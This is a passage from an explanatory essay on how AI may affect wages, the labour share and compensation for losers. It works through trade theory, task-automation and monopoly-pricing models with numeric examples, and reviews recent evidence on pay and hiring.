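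AI fits the second description better, since firms in most countries can buy access to much the same models. But some will adopt them faster than others, which matters a great deal for workers. Suppose AI makes watchmakers 10% more productive in most of the world, and the world price of watches falls by 10% while the price of wheat stays the same. Consider two small countries that start out like the one in the example.

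In the country whose watchmakers adopt AI, the lower price and the lower cost cancel out. The money wage stays the same but buys about 5% more because watches are cheaper. In the country whose watchmakers keep their old methods, the price falls but costs do not, which is the original 1941 case. The money wage there falls by 15%, leaving workers about 10% worse off even after allowing for cheaper watches.

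The theorem applies as it stands to industries that compete with AI but do not use it, such as a call-centre industry that still relies on people while its foreign rivals automate. For an economy that adopts AI itself, the theorem covers only the part of the change that comes through prices, so the analysis must also include AI's direct effect on costs.

### Which industry improves and which input it saves

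A new technology can favour labour or capital in two ways. Its sector bias is how much more it improves some industries than others, for example labour-intensive ones more than capital-intensive ones. Its factor bias is how much it leads firms to use less labour relative to capital, or the reverse, at a given wage and return to capital.

When one industry improves in a small country that makes both goods at fixed world prices, sector bias (which industry improves) alone determines what happens to wages. *Factor intensities, technological progress, and the terms of trade* (Findlay and Grubert, 1959) is one of the earliest statements of this result. People who worry about AI replacing workers are usually thinking of factor bias (whether the technology saves labor or capital), which doesn't determine what happens to wages in this case.

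If an AI tool lets watchmakers produce the same output with the same machines and 13% fewer workers, a watch becomes about 10% cheaper to make, because labour is three quarters of the cost. Although the tool replaces workers, at fixed world prices it raises the wage by 15% and lowers the return to capital by 5%, just as any other 10% saving in watchmaking would. Watchmakers can sell as many watches as they like at the world price, so they expand and compete for workers until the higher wage offsets the saving.

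The outcome can be the opposite when prices respond. Suppose the closed economy where people spend half their income on each good adopts the same tool, and its firms cannot substitute between labour and capital at all. The workers the tool frees cannot all move into wheat, because each would need three machines and none are spare. They can all find work only if the country makes more watches, and to sell the extra watches, their price has to fall by about 20% relative to wheat. The real wage then falls by 5% and the real return to capital rises by 15%. If firms could substitute easily enough to keep their cost shares constant, both would rise by 5%.

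Krugman (2000), in *Technology, Trade, and Factor Prices*, thought that much of the dispute over technology and wages came from confusing the models economists share with the simplified cases they use to teach them. He argued that the factor bias of a technological change matters, except when the change takes place in a small open economy that cannot affect world prices.

A list of the jobs AI can do is not enough to predict its effect on wages. Software, translation and clerical work are labour-intensive, so better technology in these sectors would raise wages if prices stayed fixed. But prices will probably change as AI spreads across many countries. The effect on wages then also depends on how much more of these services people buy as they get cheaper and how easily firms can substitute capital for labour.

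### Machines that replace workers one for one

Korinek and Stiglitz analyse a starker possibility, in which a machine can do everything a worker does. In their model, output depends on ordinary capital and on the total number of workers, human and machine. To put numbers on it, suppose the economy makes a single good according to the formula:

output = capital^(1/3) × (human workers + machine workers)^(2/3)

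Human workers initially receive two thirds of output and the owners of capital one third. Then machines equal to 10% of the workforce are added, while the amount of ordinary capital stays the same.

Total labour, human and machine, rises by 10%, and output rises by 6.6%. Each worker has less capital to work with, so the wage falls by 3.1%. Human workers lose income equal to 2.09% of initial output. The owners of existing capital gain 2.19% of initial output, because more labour now uses their buildings and equipment. Income from the machines is 6.46% of initial output.

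The workers' loss nearly equals the capital owners' gain, and Korinek and Stiglitz prove that the two are exactly equal for a very small number of machines. With competition and constant returns, payments to labour and capital use up all of output. Adding one machine raises output by what that machine earns, which leaves nothing extra for anyone else, so whatever capital owners gain must come from lower wages.

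The remaining 0.1% arises because the wage falls gradually as machines are added. The first machine adds output worth the old wage, but once all the machines are in place, it earns only the new, lower wage. The owners of capital keep the difference. Like the gain from removing a tariff, this gain is the area of a triangle, equal to half the fall in the wage times the number of machines.

Whether the country gains much therefore depends on who owns the machines and what they cost. The net gain is 0.1% of output if the machines' earnings all go to foreign owners or only cover the cost of building and running them. In either case, about $20 moves from workers to capital owners for each $1 of net gain. If residents own machines that cost almost nothing, the country gains nearly the full 6.6%.

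The net gain grows relative to the loss as the number of machines increases. If machines double the total workforce, the wage falls by 21%. Human workers lose 13.8% of initial output and the owners of existing capital gain 19.6%, so the country has a net gain of 5.8% even if all the machines' earnings go abroad.

These results depend on the economy producing only one good. In the small country that makes watches and wheat, adding ten machine workers to the hundred human ones would not change the wage. Jones explains why in his account of the Rybczynski theorem. When the supply of one factor grows and prices stay the same, the industry that uses that factor intensively expands and the other shrinks. Watchmaking would grow by 15%, wheat growing would shrink by 5%, and together they would employ all the machines at the old wage. Watches would become cheaper and the wage would fall only if many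 countries added machines.

The fall in the wage may also be temporary. If ordinary capital grew by 10% as well, each worker would have as much capital to work with as before, and the wage would return to its old level. Korinek and Stiglitz show that capital and machine labour can keep growing together indefinitely if both are cheap enough to reproduce. Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero, but workers are no poorer than before. Korinek and Stiglitz cite research by Berg and colleagues suggesting that capital could take decades to catch up.

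The supply of land and other natural resources does not grow to meet demand. If production needs them, they become the bottleneck, real wages fall, and their owners collect the gains. Workers can lose even if production does not need land, because richer people bid up the price of housing.

### Why the compensation claim still holds

The 1941 paper's prediction that wages will fall does not necessarily apply to AI. The same 10% improvement can lower or raise the real wage by 5%, depending on whether prices respond. The claim that AI will make workers poorer therefore needs evidence about AI itself.

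The claim that the winners could compensate the losers also applies to a new technology, but it rests on a different premise. In Samuelson's argument about trade, a country that opens its borders can still afford everything it used to consume. With a new technology, firms can still use the old methods, so the country can still make everything it used to make. If the new method is better, the country has extra output to share, so with costless transfers everyone can gain.

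A trading country can still lose overall if its terms of trade worsen enough, for example because AI abroad has lowered the world price of its exports.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that technological progress by definition allows an economy to produce more, so the winners must gain more dollars than the losers lose. The definition doesn't determine how much more. The next table compares the cases above, with gains and losses as percentages of initial national income. Its last column shows how much of the winners' gain would be needed to compensate workers in full.

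| Case | Real wage | Workers | Owners of existing capital | Whole country | Share of gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better wheat growing, fixed world prices | −5% | −2.5 | +7.5 | +5.0 | 33% |
| Better wheat growing, closed economy | +5% | +2.5 | +2.5 | +5.0 | None |
| Machine workers whose earnings go abroad or only cover their cost | −3.1% | −2.09 | +2.19 | +0.10 | 95% |
| Machine workers that residents own and that cost nothing | −3.1% | −2.09 | +2.19 | +6.56 | 24% |

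In the third case, the owners of ordinary capital receive the whole gain, and the machines' owners may earn no unusual profit. A fund that collected only from AI companies would miss the people who gained. If foreign machines were priced above the competitive level, the country's small gain could become a loss.

Korinek and Stiglitz think compensation is, if anything, harder after trade opens than after a new technology arrives. Trade benefits a country only by changing relative prices, which moves a lot of income between groups, while a technology can raise output without doing so. Opening to trade also changes other countries' terms of trade, and only cross-border payments could make up for their losses. The wheat examples fit this view, but the example of machines whose earnings go abroad does not, because it moves even more income per dollar of net gain than the tariff example.

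### When everyone can gain from a new technology

Korinek and Stiglitz make five observations about when a new technology can leave everyone better off. They begin with an imaginary world where people can buy insurance before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. People who might become workers would insure against a fall in wages. If AI then arrived, the winners would pay the losers as agreed, so every innovation would benefit everyone. They conclude that compensating workers makes the economy more efficient because it replaces insurance that workers could have bought in a perfect market.

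Workers can therefore answer Hicks's hard-headed person that they could not have allowed for the risk, because they had no way to insure against it. Nobody can write a contract about an invention that no one has imagined, and once people can describe the danger, the premium is already high. The workers' ancestors would have had to buy the policy. Innovators, who would be the natural sellers, also know more about what is coming than the buyers do.

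However, the argument does not establish that workers should receive full compensation. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that innovators would have little reason to make an effort if they had insured away all their returns. Even an ideal contract might therefore leave workers with part of the loss.

Korinek and Stiglitz's next observation is the closest to the 1941 corollary. If markets work well once the technology has arrived, and redistributing money costs nothing, everyone can gain. They consider it rational for workers to resist a technology that will make them poorer without compensation, as the Luddites did when they opposed textile machinery in England. Where workers are a majority of voters, innovators have a selfish reason to support redistribution.

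If redistribution is costly, the gain may run out before the losers are fully compensated. In the example where the machines' earnings go abroad, losing 5 cents of every dollar in the transfer from capital owners to workers would make full compensation impossible. In the example of better wheat growing at fixed world prices, workers would still break even if two thirds of the money were lost.

In slides for a talk in September 2017, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek and Stiglitz judged that the distortions from redistribution were "almost surely" small enough for everyone to gain. In their paper that December, they still thought it likely that everyone could gain, partly because governments can change patent rules and other institutions as well as taxes, but they could not entirely rule out the opposite. Neither document estimates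 the costs of the distortions.

Fourth, Korinek and Stiglitz observe that a new technology can leave everyone worse off if markets work badly, even when redistribution is free. They give the example of farming before the Great Depression. Better methods sharply lowered the price of food, and farm incomes fell with it. Farmers needed money to move to the cities, but the value of their farms had dropped and they could not borrow. They bought fewer manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too. The new methods still made it possible to produce more, but farmers could not move to the jobs where they would have produced it. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Depression, based on a model in which city wages do not adjust.

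Finally, a firm may profit from an innovation that adds nothing to what the economy can produce, or even reduces it. Korinek and Stiglitz mention high-frequency trading, in which financial firms compete to trade fractions of a second before others. If an innovation mainly takes profits from other firms, its winners may not gain enough to repay the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that most AI is like this, but the possibility means that a company's profits from AI don't measure what society has gained.

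In all five cases, "everyone" means broad groups such as workers and entrepreneurs. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that changes that harm nobody are very hard to find if one counts every individual, including the business owner ruined by a rival's invention. A payment that restores the average worker's income would still leave some workers poorer, because a fall in the average wage can include a large loss for a translator and a gain for an electrician.

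## Checking whether wages fall, and whose

The argument for compensation assumes that AI makes workers poorer. The examples so far had one kind of worker, and most had a fixed amount of capital. In reality, workers differ, and people build more capital when it pays well. Both facts affect whether wages fall, and whose.

### Why a third factor weakens the theorem

Stolper and Samuelson found that their result holds for any number of goods but conceded that a third factor of production weakens it. With two factors, knowing that each worker has less capital to work with is enough to conclude that real wages fall. With three, what an extra worker adds to output depends on the amounts of both other factors, and one can rise while the other falls. A factor's pay can therefore fall relative to the others' without falling in real terms. Stolper and Samuelson did not try to list the possible outcomes.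 People who apply the theorem to "labour" and "capital" in the age of AI are lumping different factors into two composite ones, which Stolper and Samuelson declined to do because they thought it would only make the theory look more realistic.

Whether wages fall, and whose, depends on which factors of production are complements and which are substitutes. Two factors are complements if more of one raises the other's earnings, and substitutes if more of one lowers them. Software that designs kitchens is a substitute for the designer and a complement to the fitter, who has more kitchens to install.

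To see the effect in numbers, take the one-good economy from the previous section, where AI supplied machine workers, and divide its human workers equally into office workers and manual workers:

output = capital^(1/3) × office work^(1/3) × manual work^(1/3)

Office workers, manual workers and capital owners each start with a third of output. Machines then add 10% to the amount of office work, and output rises by 3.2%. The office wage falls by 6.2%, because the machines compete directly with office workers, while the manual wage rises by 3.2%. The average human wage falls by 1.5%. A payment that restored the total wage bill would cover less than half of what office workers lost.

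The United States has already seen such a split. Over the past four decades, automation lowered the relative pay, and in some cases the real pay, of people who did routine work in factories and offices, while groups that kept their tasks, such as people with postgraduate degrees, gained.

### What changes when capital can grow

In the office example, the return to capital rises by 3.2%, which gives people a reason to build more capital. Office workers also have a reason to become manual workers. The table shows wages when the amount of capital, workers' occupations, or both can adjust.

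| What adjusts | Office wage | Manual wage | Average human wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6.2% | +3.2% | −1.5% |
| Capital grows until its return is back to normal | −4.7% | +4.9% | +0.1% |
| Office workers retrain until both wages are equal | −1.6% | −1.6% | −1.6% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 5% of office workers retrain and change jobs, the wage loss is spread evenly among workers, but the average wage barely changes. New capital raises the average wage, but office workers who cannot retrain still lose most of what they would lose without it.

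Acemoglu and Restrepo describe the same forces in *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, using a model with two skill levels. Automation lowers the wages of the workers it displaces, and the effects spread to other workers. It also makes the economy more productive, which raises the pay of every factor. In the long run the productivity gain outweighs the displacement, because capital grows until the interest rate returns to its original level.

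*Capital and Wages* (2025), a lecture by Daron Acemoglu, takes up the separate question of whether more capital always helps workers. It does under competition, constant returns and a given technology. Each additional machine adds less output than the last, so the return on all machines falls, and workers gain what the owners of existing machines lose. But cheap and plentiful capital also encourages firms to automate, and if they automate enough, the wage can fall. In Acemoglu's model of a growing economy, wages rise over the long run, but a higher saving rate lowers them at first and can slow their later growth.

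### The argument that workers gain on average

Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, argue that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. They also argue that it will raise the average wage if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as most data suggest they have. The earlier working paper, Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), contains proofs of three results:

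- The average real wage rises as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.
- At least one kind of worker gains, whatever happens to those prices.
- Every kind of worker gains if people can move between occupations so freely that the gaps between wages stay the same.

Suppose, for example, that an economy with one good and one kind of worker produces 150 a year. Its capital is worth 500 and costs firms 10% a year in interest and wear, so capital owners receive 50 and workers receive 100. A new technology then raises output to 156 with the same workers and capital. If capital still costs 10%, its owners still receive 50, and competition between firms raises workers' total pay by the extra 6, to 106. Any capital that firms add later earns only what it adds to output, so it doesn't reduce workers' pay either.

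The result depends heavily on the cost of capital. If it rises from 10% to 12%, capital owners receive 60 and workers 96, less than they started with. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology would raise the interest rate permanently, since in standard models it depends on people's patience and the economy's growth rate. But by the same reasoning, a long period of very fast AI-driven growth would raise the rate.

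The result could also fail for several other reasons. Natural resources could again be the bottleneck, for example if robots needed a rare mineral. If technology weakened competition, firms could raise their mark-ups (the gap between price and cost) at workers' expense, although high mark-ups would do no harm if they stayed constant. And if robots could do everything people do, labour would no longer be the scarce input, so the gains would no longer go to workers. Caselli and Manning also compare only long-run positions, and a worker could spend a whole career in the transition they leave out.

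Where the result holds, it weakens the case for collecting money from AI firms in particular. If the average wage rises, the workers who gain receive more than the others lose. Caselli and Manning point out that a government could in principle compensate everyone by taxing only labour income, not robots. However, this could use up nearly all of the winners' gain. In the office example with additional capital, it would take 95% of what the manual workers gain. Caselli and Manning also acknowledge that redistribution is politically difficult, especially if the winners and losers live in different countries.

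### When workers and machines become interchangeable

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the case in which machines become able to do everything humans can, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). They treat production as a large number of small tasks that all have to be done. People can do any of these tasks, while machines can do only the simpler ones, but progress keeps adding to the tasks machines can do.

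At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over simple tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and more gets done. As the range widens, the same workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and an extra worker there adds less. Eventually firms do just as well to put some people back on tasks that machines can do. From that point a worker and a unit of capital are interchangeable, so they earn the same. The economy reaches it when:

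share of tasks automated = capital per worker ÷ (1 + capital per worker)

Here one unit of capital is the amount that can replace one worker on an automated task. With one unit per worker, the threshold comes when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten units it comes at 91%, and with a hundred at 99%. Wages can therefore collapse before machines can do every task.

Wages can fall suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital per worker, and tasks are such strong complements that doing more of one is of little use without the others. The wage peaks at 6.7 times its level in an economy without automation, when machines can do about 83% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91% of tasks, the wage has fallen 85% from its peak, back to its starting level. Someone who looked only at the wage up to the peak would have had good reason to expect it to keep rising.

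In the same example, output per worker still rises during the collapse, from 8.6 at the peak to 11 at the threshold. Workers lose 5.7 and capital owners gain 8.1, so full compensation would take 71% of the owners' gain. The premises about wages and the winners' gains both hold here, although the example has little to do with the Stolper–Samuelson theorem.

The likelihood of the collapse depends on what Korinek and Suh call a race between automation and capital accumulation. With more capital per worker, automation can go further before wages collapse. If capital could adjust at once, wages would keep rising until machines could do every task, and then collapse. Full automation lowers wages no matter how much people save.

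Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

- If some tasks always remain out of reach and automation proceeds at its historical pace, wages rise indefinitely.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, growth is much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- The same happens, sooner, if full automation takes only five years.
- If AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones, wages collapse and then recover once enough capital has accumulated.

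Workers would need support for a limited period in the last scenario and permanently in the second and third. Korinek and Suh also consider ways wages might hold up. Society could reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, or AI could speed up research enough to raise the return to every factor.

Caselli and Manning's optimism and Korinek and Suh's warnings mostly apply to different circumstances. In both analyses, wages can rise while people are still needed and capital has had time to grow. They leave open how soon AI will do nearly everything and whether investment will keep up until then.

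### A smaller share of income can go with a higher wage

The theorem and the case for compensation are about the real wage. Newspapers often report the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, as a measure of how well workers are doing, but it can fall while pay is rising. It equals pay per hour divided by output per hour, so it falls whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay.

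Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, worked out when AI lowers one and when it lowers both. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, which measures how readily firms switch between them. An elasticity of 2 means that if labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to AI, firms use 2% more labour relative to AI. In Yango's model:

output = physical capital^α × (combined work of people and AI)^(1−α)

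Here α is the share of income that goes to physical capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery. With the amounts of physical capital and human work held fixed, a 1% increase in AI has these effects:

- Change in output per hour = (1 − α) × s
- Change in the labour share = −ρ × s
- Change in the wage = (1 − α − ρ) × s

Here, s is AI's share of the combined earnings of people and AI, and ρ is 1 minus 1/elasticity. The wage effect is the sum of the other two effects. The extra output raises the wage, and AI's displacement of workers lowers it.

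The labour share falls if the elasticity is above 1 (ρ > 0), but the wage falls only if it is above 1/α (ρ > 1 − α). If α is one third, the second threshold is 3, so at elasticities between 1 and 3, AI raises the wage but lowers the labour share. Yango uses an elasticity of 2 and finds that 10% more AI raises output by 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share by 1%.

The difference is clearer with a larger change, so the next table applies Yango's production function to a tenfold increase in AI, starting from a labour share of 53% and with α at 0.33, as in the model.

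| Elasticity between labour and AI | Output | Real wage | New labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +15% | +41% | 65% |
| 1 | +37% | +37% | 53% |
| 2 | +64% | +13% | 37% |
| 3.03 (1/α) | +76% | 0 | 30% |
| 5 | +86% | −11% | 25% |

In the third row, the labour share falls by 16 percentage points, yet workers earn 13% more, so compensation for lost income would be zero. Someone might still favour sharing the gains more equally, but that is a different argument from compensating losers.

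The threshold of 1/α assumes that physical capital is fixed but, as before, the effect on wages depends on whether capital keeps up with automation. With an elasticity of 5, the wage falls by 11% because the combined workforce of people and AI has too few buildings and too little equipment. If physical capital grew two and a half times, enough to restore its old return, the wage would instead rise by 20%.

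Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible, because estimates for capital and labour in general mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and reach only about 1.3. But the paper acknowledges that direct estimates for labour and AI are scarce. The general estimates describe equipment that needed people to run it, and AI that can do a whole job by itself could be a much closer substitute for labour. The elasticity may also rise as AI improves, so a good estimate for today's systems might soon be out of date.

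### Estimates for twelve countries

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, used historical data to try to determine whether a falling labour share raises or lowers wages. They start from the same identity, that the wage equals the labour share times output per hour. A technology that reduces the labour share lowers wages directly, but if it makes better use of capital, it also raises output per hour. They prove that, with competition and constant returns, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per hour of work. When the labour share is above that level, more automation raises wages.

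Autor and Kausik then fitted a standard production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019, and for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. They found that the labour share was above the wage-maximising level in all twelve countries. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share goes with a 2.4% rise in the average wage. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth over the period to the falling labour share. In the other countries, the share rose slightly on average, and they estimate that this reduced wage growth by about 6%.

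Autor and Kausik acknowledge several limits. Their estimates concern the average wage, so some workers could lose while the average rises. They also assume that technology or investment drives the labour share down. If the share falls because firms have gained market power and are collecting rents (income above what is needed to keep them in business), wages fall too, with nothing to make up for the loss.

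The statistical evidence is also thin. The fitted equation explains 23% of the variation in its outcome variable for the United States and 15% for the other countries, which Autor and Kausik had to pool because they had too few years of data for each. The data end before generative AI came into wide use.

A more basic problem is that the answer depends on the units in which one measures capital. Autor and Kausik hold total factor productivity (the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not account for) constant while the labour share changes. In the simplest version of their equation, with an elasticity of 1, this makes a 1% fall in the labour share change the wage by:

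labour share × ln(capital per hour) − 1, in per cent

Suppose the labour share is 0.6 and there is $200 of capital per hour of work. If capital is measured in dollars, capital per hour is 200 and the wage rises by 2.2%. If it is measured in thousands of dollars, capital per hour is 0.2 and the wage falls by 2%. The economy is the same in both cases, but each choice of unit hides a different assumption about how much more productive the new technology is, which is what one would want to find out. Their full equation has an additional term, but the result still depends on the unit. In theory, wages can rise as the labour share falls, as Yango's model also illustrates, but the claim that they would rise in all twelve countries is much less secure.

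### What has happened to pay and hiring so far

American workers' share of income is at a record low. Wages and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The country is on track for its first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. A narrower official measure of the labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

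These figures do not show that pay has fallen. Output per hour grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that rate, the labour share would have to drop by more than about 1.1 percentage points in a year before an hour's pay bought less of what businesses produce. For the third quarter alone, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives annualised changes of +3.6% in output per hour and −0.7% in labour costs per unit of output, which implies that hourly pay was rising at about 2.9% a year before inflation. Real pay rose only if consumer prices rose more slowly.

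The figures also do not show that AI is responsible. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share of business income going to labour fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001. The decline therefore began long before generative AI. Economists have also blamed globalisation, weaker unions, an ageing population and the growth of dominant firms. AI may have added to the decline recently, but a national figure cannot separate its effect from theirs.

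Studies of particular jobs come closer. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. The comparison accounts for changes that affect a whole firm, so a bad year at some employers cannot explain the result. But something other than AI, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom, may have affected the same occupations. A relative decline also does not show how many jobs the economy lost in total.

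Pay in the exposed occupations hardly changed, so the young people who lost out were mainly those whom firms did not hire. Their loss differs from the one in the theorem, where everyone has a job and the wage falls for all of them. An average wage does not reflect the loss of those who were not hired, because it covers only people in work.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found much smaller effects in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The study compares workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with others that did not, which ties differences between them to AI more directly than the payroll study does.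 It would miss any effect that reached both groups equally, such as a fall in the going wage for a whole occupation. It also covers only the first two years of chatbots, before firms could hand entire tasks to AI agents.

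## Checking for increasing returns, market power and unemployment

When AI lowers some people's wages, the winners can compensate them only if the country as a whole has gained. Stolper and Samuelson's 1941 model guarantees that gain by assuming constant returns, competition and full employment. AI gives reasons to doubt all three assumptions. If one fails, different people may lose, or the gain may shrink or disappear. Compensation is impossible only if the gain disappears.

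### What the assumptions guarantee

Under competition, each worker and each machine earns its marginal product, the output that one more of them adds. With constant returns, these payments use up the whole output. In watchmaking, 1% more workers raise output by 0.75% and 1% more machines raise it by 0.25%, for a total of 1%. Workers therefore receive 75% of revenue, and machine owners receive the other 25%.

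Competition and full employment also put the country on its production frontier, where it cannot make more of one good without making less of another. Samuelson's proof depends on this, because off the frontier the new output can be worth less than the old. That can happen if firms hold back output to keep their prices up, or if some workers are idle.

Better technology never reduces what a country could produce, but a government that only redistributes income afterwards is limited to what firms actually produce.

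### Models that cost a lot to train and little to run

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes digital technologies as expensive to develop and deploy but cheap to use. This is a case of increasing returns, because a firm that has trained a model can double its output without doubling its costs. If 1% more of every input raised output by 1.2%, paying each input its marginal product would cost 120% of revenue. The firm therefore has to charge more than the cost of running the model one more time to recover the cost of training.

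Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $1 per task to run. Buyers would use it for 12 billion tasks if it were free, and 1 billion fewer for each dollar added to the price. Their gain is what the tasks are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Price per task | Tasks | Buyers' gain | Supplier's profit after training | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (running cost) | 11 billion | $60.5 billion | −$10 billion | $50.5 billion |
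| $2 (supplier breaks even) | 10 billion | $50 billion | 0 | $50 billion |
| $6.50 (highest profit) | 5.5 billion | $15.1 billion | $20.3 billion | $35.4 billion |

Increasing returns do little harm by themselves. At the break-even price, the only loss is that nobody uses the model for tasks worth between $1 and $2, which forgoes 1% of the total gain. A monopoly price eliminates 30% of the gain and gives the supplier more than half of what remains. The winners could still compensate the losers if the supplier is domestic and its profits can be redistributed. If the supplier is abroad, the country keeps only the buyers' gain of $15.1 billion.

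High training costs also limit how many suppliers can survive. If two firms each paid to train a model, they would have to charge about $3.30 to break even. Buyers would then gain $37.9 billion, less than with a single supplier that only broke even, but far more than with a monopolist.

Athey and Scott Morton point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips, the small number of companies whose models other products depend on, and established firms' control of phone operating systems and office software. Openly available models may keep prices down, and Athey and Scott Morton note that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how quickly a rival can catch up. But competing at the frontier is expensive. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, reports that Anthropic, the leading developer of generative AI by revenue, has commitments for nearly $1 trillion in total future spending. A company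 with commitments that large cannot sell its product for little more than it costs to run. Athey and Scott Morton also warn that if regulators restrict profits too much, firms may have less reason to develop better models.

Competition can fail in the labour market too. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policies that have strengthened employers, and little of it to AI. However, AI might give employers another bargaining tool. If a firm gets its staff to accept lower pay by threatening to replace them with AI, output does not change and the owners gain exactly what the workers lose. The owners could still fully compensate the workers, but only by giving up their entire gain.

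### When a foreign supplier sets the price

Athey and Scott Morton model AI as an imported input whose supplier sets the price. The simplest version of their model has two traded goods at fixed world prices and two factors of production, skilled and unskilled workers. Firms in one industry can buy AI, and do so only if it lowers their costs. National income therefore cannot fall when AI arrives, whatever the supplier charges. As in the Stolper–Samuelson theorem, one group of workers gains and the other loses.

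Athey and Scott Morton show that workers displaced by AI can lose a second time if AI later becomes more expensive, even though firms then have more reason to hire them again. They call this "double harm". In their numerical example, an industry without AI employs three unskilled workers for every skilled one. With some AI, the ratio falls to 0.4. With a lot of AI, it returns to three, but the industry employs far fewer workers altogether. Unskilled workers can be worse off at that point than before AI arrived. A higher price for AI then hurts them further, because it shrinks an industry whose workers are again mostly unskilled.

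In a second version, one of the goods is a local service that the country cannot trade. Athey and Scott Morton argue that cheaper AI could make this service so expensive that both groups' real wages fall. That result is hard to reconcile with the version's other assumptions. When the service becomes more expensive, its providers gain what its buyers lose. Since wages are the only income in this version and the country as a whole saves money on AI, at least one group's real wages should rise.

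In their main model, the country trades neither good. The industry that uses AI contains many firms with slightly different products, each of which charges a mark-up over its costs. A firm that adopts AI stops employing unskilled workers altogether. They crowd into the rest of the economy, where each additional worker adds less, so their wage falls. The AI supplier charges one fee for access and another for each use, and both go abroad. The usage fee raises firms' costs, while the access fee reduces the number of firms that can stay in business, which leaves buyers with less choice. The effect of AI on the country's real income is:

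real income with AI ÷ real income without = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + access fee))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (money income with AI ÷ money income without)^(1 + α/(σ − 1))

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the industry using AI, F is the fixed cost each firm pays with or without AI, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between firms' products. Money income is measured relative to prices in the rest of the economy.

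Suppose α is one half, σ is 3, AI lowers unit costs by 20%, and the access fee is a quarter of F. The country then gains only if its money income falls by less than 4.4%. If money income falls by 6%, real income falls by 2.1%. Without the access fee, the country would gain if its money income fell by less than 8.5%.

Athey and Scott Morton find that when the supplier charges only a usage fee, AI usually benefits the country but harms unskilled workers. The country is more likely to lose if the supplier charges both fees and if displaced workers can produce little in other jobs. If AI also takes over most skilled work, skilled workers may lose too. Capping only one of the fees does not solve the problem, because the supplier can raise the other.

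A simpler example shows how a country can lose even though every buyer chose to adopt AI. An employer replaces a worker who costs $50 a day with foreign AI that costs $45. The employer saves $5 a day, and the country pays $45 abroad for work it used to do itself. If the worker's next job adds $50 a day, the country is $5 better off. If it adds only $30, the worker loses $20, which the employer's $5 saving cannot cover, and the country is $15 worse off.

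With flexible wages and competition, the second outcome would not occur, because the worker would rather stay for $44 than leave for $30, and the employer would rather pay $44 than $45. Athey and Scott Morton's model includes this limit on the supplier's power. As displaced workers push wages down, the supplier must keep its fees low enough to stop firms from going back to human labour. The country loses only if something else also goes wrong, such as wages not falling, or firms competing imperfectly with each other, as in the main model.

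The main model has no exports, so it leaves out how the country earns the money to pay the fees. In practice the country would have to sell something abroad, so the 1941 condition about the terms of trade applies again. If a country imports AI worth 4% of its national income and the supplier raises the price by a quarter, the country loses about 1% of its income. It loses more if AI also lowers the world price of its exports. Athey and Scott Morton raise this possibility for call centres but leave it to future research.

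The country's position may also weaken over time. When AI first arrives, a firm can refuse a bad offer and keep its staff. Once those people have left and their skills have faded, refusing becomes much more expensive. Athey and Scott Morton call this a loss of capability and expect it to make it harder for a country to bargain over the price.

### When each firm ignores the spending it removes

*The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper discussed in the politics newsletter Unpopular Front, describes how firms might replace more workers than is good for the firms themselves. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker then has less to spend, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

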